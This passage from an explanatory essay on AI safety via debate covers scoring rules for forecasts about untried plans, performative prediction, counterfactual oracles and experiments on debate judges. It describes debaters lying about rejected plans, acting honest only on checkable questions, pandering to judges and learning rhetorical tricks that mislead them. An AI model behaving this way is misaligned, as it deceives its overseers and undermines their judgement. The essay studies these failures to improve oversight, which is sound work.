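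They also propose continuing each game many times from the same starting point with different random numbers, and scoring forecasts against how often an event happens. A debater who said 70% could then be right or wrong about that probability. The replays provide a way to check the chance when there is no fact about the result, which Hájek's untossed coin lacks. They would also give a judge the repeated samples that Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol for random steps needs.

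Overseers could use such games to test whether judges side with the better counterfactual argument, and they could train debaters on the results. But to test the mask mandate claim this way, somebody would have to build a simulation of the United States in 2020, and Bob could dispute every assumption in it. Training on games also wouldn't guarantee honesty about real history, because Alice can tell the two apart and knows that overseers can rerun only the games.

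## How can claims about a policy's consequences be tested when only one policy is tried?

Researchers can reload a saved game and try the other plan, but a city council can't go back and try the other policy. Suppose measles breaks out in a city's schools in April. Alice recommends closing the schools for a month, and Bob recommends keeping them open and running vaccination clinics inside them. They agree that the outbreak will count as contained if there are fewer than 100 cases by the end of June. The council follows Bob, and there are 140 cases. Alice says closing the schools would have kept the total to 40.

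Nobody can check Alice's number, because her plan has lost, so she can promise anything about it. Only Bob's forecast for the clinics will be checked against an outcome, so once he expects the council to follow him, he has a reason to promise little. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, notes that people who made a bad decision can also always say that the alternative would have been worse. He remarks that astute politicians often prefer to talk about plans that nobody tried.

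The council could score both debaters on the plan it adopts, but this can reward them for steering it towards the worse plan.

### Paying for accuracy can favour the worse plan

Suppose one forecaster knows that the clinics have a 50% chance of containing the outbreak and that closing the schools has a 25% chance. The council will adopt the plan forecast to have the higher chance of success and score only that plan's forecast, using the logarithmic rule with higher scores being better.

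| Forecaster | Forecast for clinics | Forecast for closing | Plan adopted | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 25% | Clinics | −0.69 |
| Dishonest | 20% | 25% | Closing | −0.56 |

The forecaster isn't penalised for lying about the clinics, because nobody tries them. The lie raises the forecaster's expected score because closing will probably fail, and a probable failure is easier to forecast than an even chance. The numbers come from Othman and Sandholm's 2010 work, which Hudson summarises in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024). Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always adopts the plan with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can stop a single forecaster from gaining by such lies. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* gives a starker case, in which the forecaster earns a perfect Brier score for a plan that is certain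 to fail.

A forecaster may also steer the council towards the plan they know most about. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues analyse markets where experts take turns to revise a forecast for each plan. Each expert is rewarded for how much they improved the forecast for the plan that the organiser adopts. Suppose the market's forecast is 50% for the clinics, which is correct, and 15% for closing the schools, which Alice knows should be 25%. If she corrects only the forecast for closing, the council runs the clinics and she earns nothing. If she also pushes the forecast for the clinics below 25%, the council closes the schools and she expects to earn about 0.03 for her correction.

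Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honesty strictly best for every plan only if every plan has some chance of being adopted. Suppose the schools will certainly stay open, and two experts agree about the clinics but disagree about closing. Any given report has the same expected score for both experts, because they disagree only about something that won't happen. No rule can then make each of them strictly prefer their own honest report.

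### Paying for results

If the council only wants to know which plan is best, it can pay its adviser for results. Oesterheld and Conitzer propose giving or selling the adviser shares in the project. For example, each share might pay $1 if the outbreak is contained, and the council might offer 100 shares, the first for 1 cent, the second for 2 cents, and so on. If the adviser recommends the clinics, it buys 50 shares for $12.75 and expects them to pay $25, a profit of $12.25. If it recommended closing instead, it would buy 25 shares for $3.25 and expect a profit of $3. The adviser recommends the clinics, and the council can infer from the number of shares bought how likely the adviser thinks they are to work.

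This gives the adviser no reason to be honest about closing. Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that the council can't strictly reward honesty about any other detail of the recommended plan, such as how evenly the cases will spread between schools, because that would tempt the adviser to recommend plans whose details are easy to predict. Hudson objects that the council has to put a value on every outcome in advance, for instance by deciding how many lost school days are as bad as one case of measles.

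Shares also create bad incentives in debate. Oesterheld and Conitzer find that experts must not be able to profit when the project goes badly. But in a zero-sum debate, if Alice holds shares in containing the outbreak, Bob gains whenever it spreads, so he has an incentive to argue for the worst plan the council will accept.

### Trying the other plan one time in a hundred

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to leave the choice partly to chance. The council commits to adopting the plan with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other plan 1% of the time. It then divides the score by the probability of the plan that it adopted, so a score for closing is multiplied by 100. If $s$ is the score that Alice would expect for her closing forecast in a city that always closed its schools, she now expects

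$$0.01 \times 100 \times s = s.$$

The same cancellation works for the clinics. Steering the council no longer changes what she expects to earn, so she does best by being honest about both plans. The guarantee assumes she has no other stake in the choice, but a debater rewarded for persuading the council does have one.

The scores become very noisy. Suppose Bob says that closing has a 60% chance of working, and the true chance is 25%, as Alice says. If the council always closed the schools, Alice would lead by 0.25 per outbreak on average, and after about 27 outbreaks her average lead would be two standard errors above zero. If the council closed them only 1% of the time, her average lead would be the same, but it would take more than 3,000 outbreaks to reach two standard errors. Over 100 outbreaks, there would be a 37% chance that the council never closed the schools, and then Bob's exaggeration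 would not affect his score.

Payments also grow as the chance of trying a plan shrinks, so the organiser's budget limits how small that chance can be. If the council's largest payment for a plan would be \$2,000 before dividing by the probability of trying it, and its budget is \$100,000, the plan needs at least a 2% chance. With five such plans, the council can adopt its favourite at most 92% of the time, because the other four need at least 2% each.

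Every plan on the list must have some chance of being chosen, even a terrible one. Chen and colleagues concede that this is "simply not credible behavior", because managers who have just learned which job candidate is faster will not risk hiring the slower one. Hudson adds that training an AI system this way takes a very large amount of data when a plan's chance of being chosen is very small.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) tries to avoid random choice by using proxies. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists proxies among the known remedies, along with scoring forecasts on outcomes observed before the decision. For the measles outbreak, the council could test blood samples from a few hundred pupils and score each debater's forecast of how many are already immune. The result would be the same whichever plan the council adopts later.

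### Scoring the debaters against each other

Hudson shows that a second forecaster, which debate already has, can replace random choice. Each forecaster receives their own score for the adopted plan minus the other's. A forecaster then gains nothing by tricking the council into adopting an easily predicted plan, because the rival can predict it just as easily.

In one version, the council believes the more favourable forecast for each plan. Exaggerating a plan's chances is dangerous because it can lead the council to try that plan. If Alice says 20% for the clinics and Bob honestly says 50%, the council runs the clinics, and Alice expects to trail Bob by 0.22. If Bob instead claims 90% for closing the schools, the council closes them, and he expects to trail an honest Alice by 1.19.

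Hudson tested this with small models in a toy environment with eight possible actions. Models trained without competition became less accurate overall because they learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Models trained against a rival kept improving, and so did the decision-maker's results.

The debaters still gain nothing by being honest about the rejected plan, although a very large lie is risky. If Bob says that closing the schools has a 1% chance, Alice can say 51%, get them closed and expect to beat him by 0.46. This threat should discourage Bob from saying 1%, but not from saying 20%.

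Hudson's theorems also assume that both forecasters know the same things. Suppose both give running the clinics a 50% chance, but Alice has private evidence that closing them has a 45% chance, while Bob thinks it has 15%. If she reports 45%, the council runs the clinics and the debaters tie. If she says 51%, the council adopts the slightly worse plan of closing them, and she expects to beat Bob by about 0.25.

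Over many decisions, the judge may be able to learn which debater knows more. Babichenko studies a government that chooses plans and an opposition that recommends alternatives. The public sees what each side recommended and how the adopted plans turned out. If the two sides choose at the same time, a scoring test can identify the better-informed side, but it leads the government to make worse decisions. Babichenko's test rewards the government for matching the opposition's recommendation and penalises it for differing. If everyone knows that one plan is worth 9 and the other 1, a government trying to pass the test adopts the better plan only 10% of the time. He proves that with two options, no such test can both identify the better-informed side and always secure more than half of the achievable benefit. If one side sees the other's choice before responding, no such test works in general.

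These problems disappear if both sides also forecast the results of the plan the government adopts. The side with the smaller average squared error is the better-informed one, and a small extra reward for good results keeps the government's choices sound. A judge should therefore ask Alice to forecast the clinics' results as well as her own plan's. Her forecasts can then be tested even if the government rejects her plan, and she can't claim in July that she had always expected 140 cases.

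### What a decision reveals

So far, a forecast for a plan has meant a forecast of the plan's effects. A forecast conditional on the council adopting the plan can differ, because the council's choice is evidence about the outbreak.

Suppose the council sees confidential hospital figures and will close the schools only if the figures are bad. The true chances of containing the outbreak are as follows.

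| Hospital figures | With clinics | With closing |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 60% |
| Bad | 15% | 25% |

Closing the schools is better than running clinics by 10 percentage points, whether conditions are good or bad. But the council runs clinics only in good conditions and closes the schools only in bad ones, so the correct conditional forecasts are 50% for clinics and 25% for closing. A judge who treats these forecasts as the effects of the two plans will choose clinics, the worse plan.

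Futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal to let conditional markets steer policy, has led to a dispute over this question. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* compares the markets to studies of vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels die less often, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself does little. An earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, concludes that conditional market prices shouldn't guide decisions at all.

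Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, replies that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem. He is right about the measles example, because a choice the council made by rolling dice would reveal nothing about the hospital figures. If good and bad figures were equally likely, the forecasts would become 32.5% for the clinics and 42.5% for closing, which puts the plans in the right order. One random choice in a hundred would be enough, as long as the forecasts were conditional on that random choice. The flaw is therefore minor only if decision-makers will randomise, and the council has the same reasons to refuse as before.

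A judge in a debate has an easier option, because Bob can ask Alice for one forecast that assumes the hospital figures are good and another that assumes they are bad. This separates the effect of closing from the reason for closing, as long as the debaters can think of everything the council might know.

### Forecasts that change what happens

An accurate forecast of a plan's effect can become wrong when people read it. Perdomo and co-authors named this "performative prediction" in 2020, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a prediction that can change what it predicts.

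For example, suppose the outbreak has an 80% chance of passing 100 cases if nobody publishes a forecast, and that for every 10 points of published risk, enough frightened parents vaccinate their children to lower the real risk by 6 points. Publishing 80% would then lower the real risk to 32%, making the forecast wrong, while publishing 50% would lower it to exactly 50%.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this effect made economic forecasting hopeless. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts the later reply that if outcomes change continuously with the forecast, some forecast will match the outcome it causes, as 50% does here. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate predictions can always be found efficiently, but also shows they are often undesirable. In the measles example, a council that wanted fewer cases would do better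 to publish a false forecast of 100%, which would lower the real risk to 20%.

Publishing a forecast can make it true. Families may go to the clinics only if they expect them to work, so a published 10% chance of success could keep them away and prove correct, while a published 70% chance could fill the clinics and also prove correct. The expected Brier penalty is 0.09 for the 10% forecast and 0.21 for the 70% forecast, so a debater scored on accuracy would do better by publishing the 10% forecast. Hudson makes the general point that proper scoring rules reward forecasters for pushing the world towards more predictable outcomes.

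Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose an AI system that answers as if nobody will ever read its answer, which they call a counterfactual oracle. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the mechanism, which would work like this for the measles forecast:

1. The system writes its forecast.
2. A random device occasionally erases the forecast before anyone sees it.
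3. If the device erases the forecast, the council decides without it, and the developers score the forecast against what happens. If the council reads the forecast, the system gets no score.

The system can't tell in advance which forecasts the device will erase, so it does best by always answering 80%, the risk when nobody reads a forecast. This gives it no reason to frighten or reassure anyone. It also can't be honest only on the questions that someone will check, as Alice could with the arms treaty. If the council reads 80% and the risk then falls to 32%, the forecast was still right about what would have happened if nobody had read it.

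A counterfactual oracle would help the council less with choosing a plan. If the council would run clinics without advice, the oracle's answer covers only the clinics, not closing. The device also has to keep the whole debate from the council, because a judge who has heard it could pass on its contents. If the device erases only 1% of forecasts, scores are as rare as they are with random choice. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which the erasures happen only inside the system's own planning model, so the council could read every answer.

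### What an opponent can refute before the vote

Bob can attack Alice's reasons for closing the schools before the outcome is known. If she says that closing works because pupils infect each other in class, he can look at where people caught measles. Suppose health officials have traced the cases so far and found that each led to 1.6 others on average, with 30% of infections happening at school. Even if closing the schools prevented all of those school infections, each case would still lead to $1.6 \times 0.7 \approx 1.1$ others and the outbreak would keep growing. Alice would have to name and defend another mechanism, such as worried parents keeping their children away from other families.

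He can also check her precedents against records that the judge can read. If she cites three cities that closed their schools and contained measles, he may find that one of them vaccinated every pupil in the same week, or that she left out two cities where closures failed.

Alice may also have ignored side effects. If a fifth of the city's nurses have young children, closing the schools will keep some of them at home during an outbreak. Bob can show that her forecast assumes a fully staffed hospital without knowing how many nurses will stay home.

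Either debater can challenge the other's plan by showing that it needs more resources than are available. If Bob's clinics need 40 nurses for six weeks and the city can spare only 15, Alice can show the judge the staff list, and Bob must shrink his plan and lower his forecast.

As with the mask mandate, a debater can answer all of these objections and still exaggerate moderately. But Bob can also ask Alice for forecasts that don't depend on the vote. Most children who fall ill in the week after the vote will have caught measles before it, so neither plan can do much about them. If Alice expects 10 new cases that week and 30 appear, she has misjudged how fast the outbreak is spreading, and the council can find this out even if it never closes a school.

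## What have experiments found about debating unsettled questions?

Researchers could test debate on forecasts directly:

1. They collect questions that nobody can answer yet but that will resolve within a few months.
2. A judge states a probability for each question.
3. Two AI debaters argue about the question, and the judge states a new probability.
4. When the questions resolve, the researchers score both sets of probabilities.

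A good version would also include judges who hear only one adviser, to show whether an opponent makes a difference. None of the experiments described here takes all these steps. Some score forecasts against outcomes but have no judge, while others have a judge but use questions that will never resolve or whose answers the researchers already knew.

### Models that read each other's forecasts

The most closely related experiment scored AI forecasts of real events. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, used 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament held in the second quarter of 2025. Three models forecast each question separately. Each then read all three forecasts and the reasoning behind them, looked for weak arguments, and forecast again. The group's forecast was the median of the three.

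Some trios contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others contained three copies of one of these models. The models also received background information summarised from Metaculus users' comments. In some trios all three saw the same information, and in others each saw a different part. The table gives the mean logarithmic score, where lower is better. The p-value is the chance of a change at least this large if reading the other forecasts made no difference.

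| Trio | Background information | Score before | Score after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The gains for different models are small. A forecaster who always gave the actual outcome a probability of 60.6% would score 0.501, and one who gave it 61.8% would score 0.481. The evidence for a gain is also weaker than the p-value of 0.017 suggests, because Schneider and Schramm ran four tests and didn't adjust for this. The simplest correction, multiplying the p-value by four, gives 0.068, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

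Copies of one model did slightly worse after reading each other's forecasts, though this could be chance. Schneider and Schramm speculate that copies share the same biases, so they get no outside view from each other. But the experiment was too small to show that copies can't benefit. For copies with different information, the change could plausibly be anything from an improvement of 0.035 to a worsening of 0.051. (This assumes one trio per question, which matches the paper's significance tests, although one passage mentions 606 groups.)

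The background information didn't noticeably improve the models' first forecasts, so the experiment couldn't show whether models benefit from pooling what they know. This is a serious gap for debate, because Bob is most useful when he knows something that Alice has left out.

The models in these trios cooperated. They had no assigned sides or reward for winning, and their median forecast took the place of a judge's decision. Debate experiments often use two copies of one model, and copies gained nothing here. But that doesn't show that debate between two copies would be useless, because a debater has a reason to look for flaws that a cooperative reviewer may miss. The result also doesn't show whether a judge who read the exchange would have forecast better than the median.

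These results also suggest that a direct test would need between about 270 and 1,100 resolved questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.020 improvement in a judge's score from debate. This assumes that the improvement would vary from question to question as much as it did for the trios of different models.

### Experts and forecasters who argued for months

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters and explained their reasoning to each other. Some of the questions won't resolve until 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

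The disagreement was largest over AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups often agreed about the near future. For example, the experts expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2030, and the superforecasters by 2035. According to *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account from the You On AI Field Guide, a September 2025 follow-up found that both groups had greatly underestimated near-term progress. Even if that is right, it doesn't settle which group is closer to the truth about 2100.

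Some readers thought the participants hadn't engaged with each other enough, so the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

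The experiment had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had given extinction caused by AI less than a 1% chance in the 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to give a catastrophe more than a 10% chance. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views.

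| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Most of this movement probably had little to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them (another only corrected a typing error).

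### Two long chains pointing in opposite directions

Rosenberg and colleagues asked both the sceptics and the concerned group for the best arguments on each side. The two groups' answers matched well enough that the researchers doubted misunderstanding was the main cause of the disagreement. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first argument, that humanity will survive only if many things go right.

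This argument reverses one the sceptics made, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Suppose Bob says that extinction requires ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones. The chance of extinction is then $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. If Alice says the same of survival, the chance of survival is about 11% and the chance of extinction is about 89%. An opponent may not be able to refute any single step in either chain. The judge would first have to decide which outcome requires more steps, and neither chain establishes that.

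The two groups started from different past cases, as the debaters did when they chose governments to compare with Assad's. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The sceptics also doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps were much use for forecasting.

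### Why questions about 2030 barely narrowed the gap

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between the median pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

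The forecasts of two participants, given the aliases Riley and Flint, show why the effect was so small. Riley, who was concerned, gave a catastrophe a 30% chance and would move to 35% if the answer was yes and about 24% if it was no. Flint, a sceptic, gave it a 1.1% chance and would move only to 1.3% if the answer was yes. Their 29-point gap would shrink to about 23 points after a no and widen to about 34 after a yes.

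A confident sceptic can't expect to change their mind much. If Flint's forecast were 0.1%, Flint could consistently expect at most a 10% chance of it later rising to 1% or more, because the average of the possible later forecasts must equal today's. McCaslin and colleagues found the same difficulty when they searched for nearer events that would be informative about extinction. Each side may also interpret a yes to the same question differently. Someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine a model resisting a government's attempt to shut it down, while a sceptic imagines a harmless test that technically meets the criteria.

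The two sides agreed much more about the next thousand years. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy in that time, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. So they disagreed largely about timing, which they couldn't have discovered by debating only the question about 2100.

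Many sceptics also thought their own forecasts were worryingly high. One argued that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. A judge choosing a policy may therefore not need to decide which forecast is right, as with the flood forecasts of 3% and 7%.

### Did the organisers choose people who wouldn't change their minds?

A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten attributed the result mostly to selection. If researchers recruit very sceptical forecasters and very worried experts, it isn't surprising if the two groups disagree as much at the end as they did at the start.

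Rosenberg and colleagues say they chose people who disagreed strongly because the causes of a disagreement are easier to study when it is large. They already had the result of the 2022 tournament, in which there was also little persuasion among a broader set of specialists and superforecasters.

Selection explains much of the size of the gap. The medians for extinction in the tournament differed by a factor of about 8, while the starting medians for catastrophe in the smaller project differed by a factor of 250. Selection doesn't explain why the larger tournament also failed to produce agreement. But the sceptics in the 2023 project had already taken part in the tournament, and months of similar discussion had left their estimates below 1%. Their reactions are weak evidence of how an undecided reader would respond to the same arguments, and a debate judge is supposed to be much more like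 that reader.

Participants in other adversarial collaborations also often keep their positions. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

Another commenter on FRI's summary went further, saying that if a complicated argument fails to move smart people with good forecasting records, this is an extremely strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. But these records, like Alice's, come mostly from short-term questions. In the forecasting project that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question was open for 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues add that on some kinds of question, experts' 25-year forecasts have beaten simple extrapolation from past rates, though they were much less accurate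 than forecasts over two years or less.

For AI debate, the main lesson is that a lasting disagreement about an unresolved claim doesn't show that either side is lying. Two well-informed groups can spend months on each other's arguments, accept many of the same facts and still give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 100. But debate only requires the judge to reach a better answer, and neither project measured whether the arguments would help an observer do so. Researchers could show the forum discussions to undecided people and measure how far their views move, but they would have to wait until 2100 to know whether the views had moved in the right direction.

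### Questions with no answer to find

Some experiments do have a judge but use questions that no event will settle. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) collected 300 subjective questions for *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, mostly moral dilemmas but also contested opinions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Nobody could mark the answers right or wrong, so they tested whether a debater does better when it argues for what it believes.

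The researchers asked each of four models every question five times and took its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. Before a debate, they told a model that the judge had a personality likely to favour the view opposite to its belief, and let the model choose which side to argue. The real judge was a weaker model that had no such personality and was told to be objective.

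The models tended to choose the side that the described judge would like, rather than the one they had said they believed. This is a problem for a method that relies on debaters opening with the truth. If Alice knows that the judge distrusts forecasts of collapse, she may forecast that the regime will survive, whatever she believes, and Bob may do the same. Letting debaters choose their answers could then put both on the same wrong side.

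But the models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. This suggests that an insincere debater has some disadvantage even when no fact can expose the lie. The advantage may be limited, because another model that compared pairs of arguments rated the insincere ones as better, especially for clarity and relevance. A model that misreads the evidence on a regime may also have the same advantage when it argues for the wrong forecast, because it believes that forecast.

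When the debaters took turns, the judge also favoured the second speaker, who could answer the latest argument without facing a reply. Researchers can avoid this by having both debaters write at the same time, then showing the judge their arguments in both orders.

### Judges who start with a false belief

Experiments on disputed facts can measure whether debate brings a judge closer to the truth, which the other experiments can't. In 2025, Rahman and colleagues tested debate on claims about COVID-19 and the climate, using human judges with mainstream or sceptical views and AI judges told to imitate them. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, judges did better with debate than when they questioned a single adviser, and the AI judges that played a person with a background and beliefs were more accurate than the human judges.

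The 2026 experiment separated the effect of debate from the effect of judges' existing beliefs. Its researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. For example, a judge who wrongly thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also choose the wrong statement about how the United States regulated them. About half of the judges started with the right general belief about the subject and half with the wrong one.

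Each judge chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other people questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for either the true or the false statement, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The rise is unlikely to be chance, but the final 57.6% is only about 1.5 standard errors above the 50% that guessing would give. This estimate assumes about 92 judges in the debate group, the number implied by the percentages. The final gap of 9 percentage points between debate and a single adviser is just over one standard error. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate can correct false beliefs than that it leaves people reliably right.

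The table shows how accurate some of the AI judges were before and after a debate. The last column is for models that the researchers instructed to hold a general belief, which was right half the time.

| AI judge | No instructed belief | Instructed belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
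| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

The paper's title makes the models look worse than these results do. GPT-5.2 improved significantly without an instructed belief, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly with one. But even Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly stuck to a false belief when given one. Its accuracy was 3.5% before the debate and 20.2% after. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% without an instructed belief.

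The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information they lack. The AI judges had probably learned most of the facts in training, so they had little to gain, and their mistakes came mainly from the belief they had been given. If so, the human result is only partly encouraging for forecasts. Debaters can tell a judge how many similar governments fell, and a judge who didn't know this may forecast better. But they can't supply the missing fact, as they could with supersonic aircraft, because they don't know whether the government will fall either.

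Judges' confidence is also harder to use for forecasts. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% across all judgments in that analysis. An overseer could therefore accept only the confident verdicts, about 28% of the total here. But if the evidence supports a 70% chance that a regime will fall, a judge who is 90% confident in either answer has misread it, so accepting only confident verdicts would select for overconfidence.

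### Several judges instead of one

Pooling people's judgments helped a little more. The accuracy of majority votes by small groups of human judges rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after, and weighting the votes by confidence brought the final accuracy to 65.3%. Letting the judges talk to each other after the debate did not measurably improve accuracy further.

Discussion worked less well for panels of identical AI judges than for mixed panels. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that didn't have to agree, a judge in the minority switched to the wrong answer 25.8% of the time when it had been right, but switched to the right answer only 17.7% of the time when it had been wrong. In panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers also gave these judges different personal backgrounds, so the mix of models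 may not fully explain the gain.

Schneider and Schramm found the same pattern on real forecasts, where trios improved only if they were made up of different models. Because the two experiments agree, overseers have good reason to avoid building a panel of judges from copies of one model. Mixed panels may still share mistakes about unresolved claims.

### Persuasive debaters and training

A judge's errors are more dangerous when debaters can learn to cause them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetorical tricks shifted human judges towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

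Training can strengthen such tricks even while it improves answers. This happened in the July 2026 research update on debate games, where a harsh critic led the judge to reject correct maths solutions. So developers can't conclude that the debaters' answers are getting worse because the judge is misled, or that the judge is reliable because the answers are improving.

If the judge rejected more of Alice's forecasts over time, it would be hard to tell whether her forecasts were getting worse or Bob had learned to bully the judge. Developers could mix in questions that have already resolved, hide the answers from the debaters and the judge, and check how often the judge rejects a well-supported forecast. If harsh language sways the judge on those questions, developers should expect it to work on the treaty too. If it doesn't, Bob may have learned to use it only on questions about 2060.
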